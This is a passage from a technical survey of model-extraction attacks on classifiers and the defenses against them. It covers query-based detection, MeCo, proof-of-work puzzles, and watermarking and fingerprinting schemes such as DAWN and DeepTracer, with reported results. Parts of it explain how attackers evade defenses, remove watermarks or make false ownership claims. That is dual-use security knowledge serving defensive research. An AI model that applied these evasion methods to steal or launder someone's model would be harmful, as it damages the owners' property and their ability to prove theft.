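*D-ADD* includes a test against an attacker who knows how the defense works and mixes images of the kind the victim classifies into the queries. With 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images spread among CIFAR-100 photographs, the clone reached 27.46% accuracy, compared with 89.44% when the victim had no defense. Sending the 5,000 real images alone gave 70.48%. The researchers count this as a success because mixing no longer helps the attacker, though an attacker who leaves out the CIFAR-100 photographs still gets a clone with 70% accuracy.

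The test also leaves out an attacker who sends the same photograph twice. The misleading labels are random, and with ten classes two random labels differ nine times out of ten, so the attacker would soon find out which queries had been flagged. The attacker could then discard those answers and learn what to send instead. Storing answers, as BDPL does, would prevent this.

The researchers acknowledge that several accounts acting together are also a threat. If an account gets about 16 true answers before the defense detects it from its query window, 45,000 answers would take about 2,800 accounts and 20 million would take 1.25 million. Needing that many accounts would defeat most generator attacks, but an attacker with 1,000 well-chosen sentences or photographs would need only about 60.

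### Training the victim to teach less

Some owners may prefer to change the victim itself and leave every client's queries alone. MeCo, a defense from 2023, targets generator attacks. It randomly alters each input before classifying it, and trains the victim to stay accurate despite the alterations. An attacker who shifts an image slightly to see how the probabilities change then measures mostly noise. *D-ADD* tested MeCo against DFME, which estimates gradients in this way, and against DFMS-HL:

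| Victim's data | DFME (probabilities), no defense | DFME, MeCo | DFMS-HL (labels), no defense | DFMS-HL, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.85% | 79.98% | 97.95% | 98.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.51% | 70.20% | 73.78% | 74.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.12% | 77.25% | 89.01% | 80.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.27% | 22.12% | 68.71% | 65.85% |
| Flowers | 64.12% | 27.06% | 67.05% | 60.48% |

MeCo lowered the accuracy of DFME's clones by 14 to 37 points. DFMS-HL's clones lost at most 8.5 points, and against two victims they improved slightly. MeCo probably affects DFMS-HL less because DFMS-HL doesn't rely on estimates of the victim's gradients, which MeCo disrupts.

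MISLEADER, a defense from 2025, drops the assumption that attackers send unfamiliar inputs. It trains an ensemble to stay accurate for customers while making simulated clones perform badly. This is a more realistic target, but the victim model must still label ordinary photographs correctly, and those labels are all that an attacker with such photographs needs to copy it.

Training can also protect a network's exact weights, which is a separate problem. Kurian and Aysu presented TraintoDefend as the first defense against attacks that solve for the weights. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) later described an attack adapted to this defense.

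### Have informed attackers tried?

TraintoDefend's history is a reason to distrust a defense tested only against attackers who don't know about it. Juuti and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of PRADA, including its secret threshold, but estimated the effort evasion would take without producing the images it would require. *D-ADD* tests one evasion, mixing familiar and unfamiliar images. Zheng and colleagues let the attacker know the victim's architecture, but the attack treats each noisy answer as correct instead of averaging over neighbors. None of these tests includes an attacker who has a large supply of photographs from the victim's field and behaves like a customer.

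### Making queries more expensive

The remaining defenses give every client correct answers but try to make it hard to collect many of them. The simplest is a rate limit, a cap on how many queries an account may send per day. Another is proof of work, in which the client's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives the answer. A typical puzzle is to find a number that, when combined with the query and put through a scrambling function called a hash, gives a result starting with $b$ zero bits. Finding one takes $2^b$ attempts on average, while checking it takes one, so each extra bit doubles the client's work and adds almost no work for the service.

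Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues proposed in 2022 to adjust the puzzle's difficulty for each client. They use a measure from differential privacy to estimate how much a client's queries reveal about the victim, and set harder puzzles as the total grows. They report that this can multiply an attacker's computation by up to 100, while at most doubling it for ordinary users. As with detection, this helps most when the attacker's inputs are unusual, because an attacker who sends the same kind of photographs as a customer would get the same easy puzzles.

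The next table shows how two rules would affect attacks of different sizes. One rule limits each account to 1,000 queries a day, and the other requires solving a one-second puzzle for each query.

| Queries | One account, 1,000 a day | One processor, one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 day | 17 minutes |
| 45,000 | 45 days | 12.5 hours |
| 8 million | 22 years | 93 days |
| 20 million | 55 years | 231 days |

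Both rules make the big generator attacks much less attractive, though an attacker can rent a hundred processors and finish the 20 million puzzles in under three days. Using a hundred accounts would shorten the 8-million-query attack to 80 days. Neither rule does much to stop someone with 45,000 good photographs. An owner could tighten the limits, but that would also restrict a shop that sorts 45,000 product pictures a month.

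## Can an owner prove that a clone was stolen?

An owner who can't stop others from copying a classifier may still be able to show later that a rival's classifier is a copy. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three parties to such a dispute: an accuser, a suspect, and a judge who queries the suspect's model. The risk of getting caught may deter thieves, but Oliynyk and colleagues class methods for identifying copies as ways of detecting theft, not preventing it. These methods also work only if the judge can query the clone, so they are unlikely to catch a thief who keeps it private, for instance to prepare adversarial examples.

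### What counts as proof

The judge needs a test that stolen models pass and independently trained models fail, with a known error rate. Suppose the owner has 100 marked inputs, each with a secret wrong label from one of ten classes. If an independent model matches each label with probability 1/10, it will match about 10 of them, give or take 3. The suspect's model matches 40. The probability that an independent model does that well is

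$$\sum_{k=40}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{100-k} \approx 3\times10^{-15}$$

Even if the owner tested a million classifiers that were not stolen, the chance that any of them matched 40 labels would be about 3 in a billion.

The calculation assumes that the matches are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the owner puts the same small black disc on 100 cat photographs and labels them all "truck". A network that misclassifies the disc as a wheel might label nearly all of them "truck", while most networks would label none that way. If one independently trained network in 50 does this, the false-positive rate is 2%, whatever the formula gives.

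The owner therefore has to train independent models and count how many the test wrongly flags as clones. If it flags none of n models, the false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Sixty models are enough to show a rate below 5%, but showing a rate below one in a million would take three million models. Any much smaller error rate in this literature depends on an assumption about chance matches.

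### Wrong labels in the answers

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, put the mark in the service's answers:

1. The service hashes each input together with a secret key and gets a random-looking number that is always the same for that input.
2. If the number falls in a small part of its range, the service returns a wrong label. This happens for fewer than 0.5% of queries.
3. The service keeps a list of each account's wrong labels and publishes a dated hash of the list, which proves that the list existed by then without revealing it.
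4. The judge later sends the listed inputs to the suspect's model and counts the matches.

Every customer, honest or not, gets some wrong labels. A clone with enough weights memorizes them along with the right ones. In a label-only attack that expanded a small set of real images with synthetic ones, clones reproduced 100% of the wrong labels for digits, 98.23% for traffic signs and 71.17% for CIFAR-10.

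The researchers calculate that 109 marked inputs are enough for a ten-class victim if the clone must match more than half of them. The chance of a false match is then below $2^{-64}$, even after the judge has tried the lists of a million accounts. In an attack with 100,000 queries, 109 wrong labels are only 0.109% of the answers.

Small attacks are harder to mark. At the same rate, 1,000 queries would contain about one wrong label, and the service would have to answer 11% of queries wrongly to plant 109. A lower standard of proof would need fewer marks, but even ten would require answering 1% of queries wrongly. DAWN therefore offers little protection to a text classifier that a thief can copy with 1,000 sentences. Splitting an attack among accounts causes a similar problem, because each account's list gets shorter.

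### Marks trained into the victim

An owner can watermark the victim by training it to mislabel a few odd inputs that only the owner knows, which avoids giving customers wrong answers on ordinary inputs. The owner can then identify a thief who copies the weights, but the watermark usually disappears when the thief trains a clone on the victim's answers to queries. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Its victim answers 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, and also whenever $x_2 = -1$, which is the watermark. An attacker who queries only values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 gets a good clone, but it answers 0 at $x_2 = -1$.

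Their remedy, the entangled watermark, makes the victim use the same features for marked and ordinary inputs. It relies on a measure of how thoroughly two groups of inputs mix inside the network:

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

Here $h_i$ is a hidden layer's output for input i, $g_i$ indicates whether the input is marked or an ordinary member of the class the owner chose as the wrong label, and T sets the scale of the distances. If the two groups are far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and S is close to 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about 1/2 and S is about 0.69. On batches that contain marked inputs, the owner minimizes the usual loss minus the sum of κS over the layers, where κ sets the weight of the mixing.

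Jia and colleagues tested this against an attacker who had the victim's training images. Clones of the digit classifier gave the secret label for 65.68% of the marked inputs, compared with 0.31% for an ordinary watermark. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 18.74% and 7.83%, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models. The researchers say that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. A test at that level would wrongly flag up to one innocent model in twenty, which is a weak standard for an accusation of theft.

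*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds the marked inputs from the victim's own classes. It chooses four classes spread widely across the victim's features, shrinks one image from each, and tiles the four into a single picture. For CIFAR-10 the classes are airplane, cat, horse and truck, and the secret label is "frog", the class to which an unmarked model gives the lowest probability for such pictures. A clone that recognizes cats and trucks has to learn most of the features in the marked pictures.

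During training, an extra loss pulls each picture's output toward the center of its labeled class and pushes it away from the other centers. The owner then makes a practice clone and keeps pictures that both the victim and the practice clone classify as "frog" but an unmarked model doesn't. The final test uses the 2,000 pictures that the practice clone labels "frog" most confidently. A suspect model is flagged as a clone if it labels more than 20% of them "frog".

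The table shows each clone's accuracy, followed by its share of marked pictures with the secret label. The victims returned only labels.

| Victim's data | Victim's accuracy | Jacobian-based attack | Knockoff Nets | DFME (data-free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.49% | 80.69% / 86.90% | 64.57% / 100% | 68.21% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.59% | 57.98% / 77.10% | 67.01% / 74.70% | 16.69% / 97.15% |
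| CIFAR-100 | 50.72% | 14.07% / 31.50% | 34.18% / 100% | 5.18% / 75.60% |

Every clone exceeded the 20% threshold. In the same tests, the entangled watermark survived in only 4.67% of cases when Knockoff Nets copied the CIFAR-10 victim. But DeepTracer may be less effective against attacks that use few queries. In another CIFAR-10 test, the clone's match rate was above 90% with a million queries or more but only 31.45% with 200,000. Many attacks that send real photographs use fewer than 50,000 queries.

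### Does a clone trained on synthetic images inherit the mark?

DAWN marks some of the attacker's own queries, so the attacker can't avoid the marked inputs by training the clone on synthetic images. At the rate above, a generator attack with 8 million queries would receive about 8,700 wrong labels. The clone may not memorize them, though, because DFMS-HL mostly trains on each new batch once, and a network is unlikely to memorize an isolated error after training on it once. Attacks that store labeled images and reuse them seem more likely to produce a clone that learns the mark. DAWN's experiments didn't include a generator attack.

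A mark trained into the victim may not carry over to a clone, because the generator may never produce anything like the owner's secret inputs. DeepTracer's Fashion-MNIST result shows that a clone can inherit the mark anyway. Its data-free CIFAR results are much weaker evidence, because nobody would deploy a ten-class clone with 16.69% accuracy. A clone that bad could also pass the test by labeling almost everything "frog", so the judge would have to check how often the suspect gives that label to ordinary images. A better experiment would use a stronger label-only attack, such as DisGUIDE.

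### Evidence without a mark

Fingerprinting works on a victim that the owner trained normally. Liu and colleagues describe a method in which the owner trains clones and independent models, then searches for adversarial examples that fool the victim and its clones but not the independent models. Another method, IPGuard, uses inputs close to the victim's decision boundary. Both depend on details that clones often fail to copy, as Jagielski and colleagues showed in a test with adversarial examples.

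*Dataset Inference* (2021) looks for traces of the owner's training data instead. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training images, and a stolen model may inherit some of that extra distance. The judge can measure an image's distance from the boundary using only labels, by moving the image in a random direction until the suspect model's predicted label changes. The test compares the distances for the owner's private images with those for public ones. Measuring 100 images can take 30,000 queries.

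Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that this test also accuses innocent models trained on different images of the same kind. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that the false-positive rate exceeds

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{kD}{8m}}\right)$$

where k is the number of private images the owner reveals, m is the size of the training set, D is the number of features that are pure noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 50,000 and D = 10, revealing ten images gives a rate above 49%, hardly better than a coin toss. Revealing 10,000 still leaves it above 30%. The formula depends on their assumptions about noise, but they also found confident false accusations in experiments with real networks. A thief can also evade the test by using adversarial training, at a cost of about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

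### Removing the mark

A thief who suspects a watermark can try to remove it from the finished clone. DAWN's researchers tried this on a CIFAR-10 clone made with ImageNet photographs:

| Treatment | Clone's accuracy | Wrong labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.41% | 100% |
| Pruning: set half the weights to zero | 86.48% | 81.18% |
| Pruning: set three-quarters to zero | 36.69% | 7.92% |
| Fine-tuning on new photographs | 84.93% | 16.83% |
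| Training a second clone on the first one's answers | 84.85% | 11.88% |

Pruning ruined the clone before it removed the mark. Fine-tuning and second-generation copying both removed it and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Each required another 100,000 photographs, labeled by the thief's own clone. Thieves with few real images did much worse. When a clone of a digit classifier was copied again, accuracy fell from 71.10% to 49.06%.

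A mark can fall below the judge's threshold and still be evidence of theft. After fine-tuning, a Caltech-256 clone matched 22.58% of its wrong labels, which corresponds to 7 out of 31. The accusation fails under DAWN's 50% rule. But if an independent model matched each label with probability 1/256, it would match seven or more about 3 times in 100 billion. The true chance is probably higher, because DAWN picks its wrong labels from the classes the victim model ranks as most probable, and other networks may make the same mistakes. Testing independent models on the same inputs would show how much higher.

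DeepTracer counters these attacks by making the mark part of the task. After two rounds of copying between different architectures, the second using only labels, a CIFAR-10 clone was 70.76% accurate and still matched 89.30% of the marked pictures. A thief who knows which four classes the mark uses can remove it more easily. Fine-tuning on similar pictures with random labels reduced the match rate to 27.10%, not far above the threshold.

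### False claims of ownership

An owner can also cheat by searching a rival's model for inputs on which it makes odd mistakes and presenting them as a watermark. Dated hashes prevent this, because the owner must commit to the marked inputs before the rival's model exists.

Liu and colleagues showed that registration dates don't prevent false accusations. The accuser trains a model on the same kind of data, makes adversarial examples that fool many networks, and registers those as the marked inputs. Models that other people train later will tend to make the registered mistakes, so the ownership test identifies them as stolen even though nobody stole anything. The attack succeeded against all the schemes they tested, including DAWN and entangled watermarks, and against Amazon's image-recognition service.

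The judge could respond by independently training other models, running the accuser's inputs on them, and rejecting the claim if they match too. An owner using DeepTracer could offer similar evidence. In tests on CIFAR-10, unmarked models and models with other watermarks matched at most 7.64% of DeepTracer's pictures. But the judge would need suitable training data for every dispute, which may be hard to get for medical scans, for example.

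### What does the law protect?

A successful test shows that the suspect's model derives from the victim, but not that the copying was illegal. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current law protects models as trade secrets and that owners lose this protection once a model leaks. Copying through queries is a harder case than a leak. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive lets people discover a secret by studying or testing a publicly available product, unless they have a legal duty not to. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act likewise doesn't count reverse engineering as an improper means of getting a secret, though neither law mentions queries to an online classifier.

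The owner's case may therefore depend largely on whether the terms of service forbid customers to train a competing model. DAWN could help enforce such a term because its marks identify the account that received the answers. But the terms would generally bind only that customer, not a company that later bought the clone.
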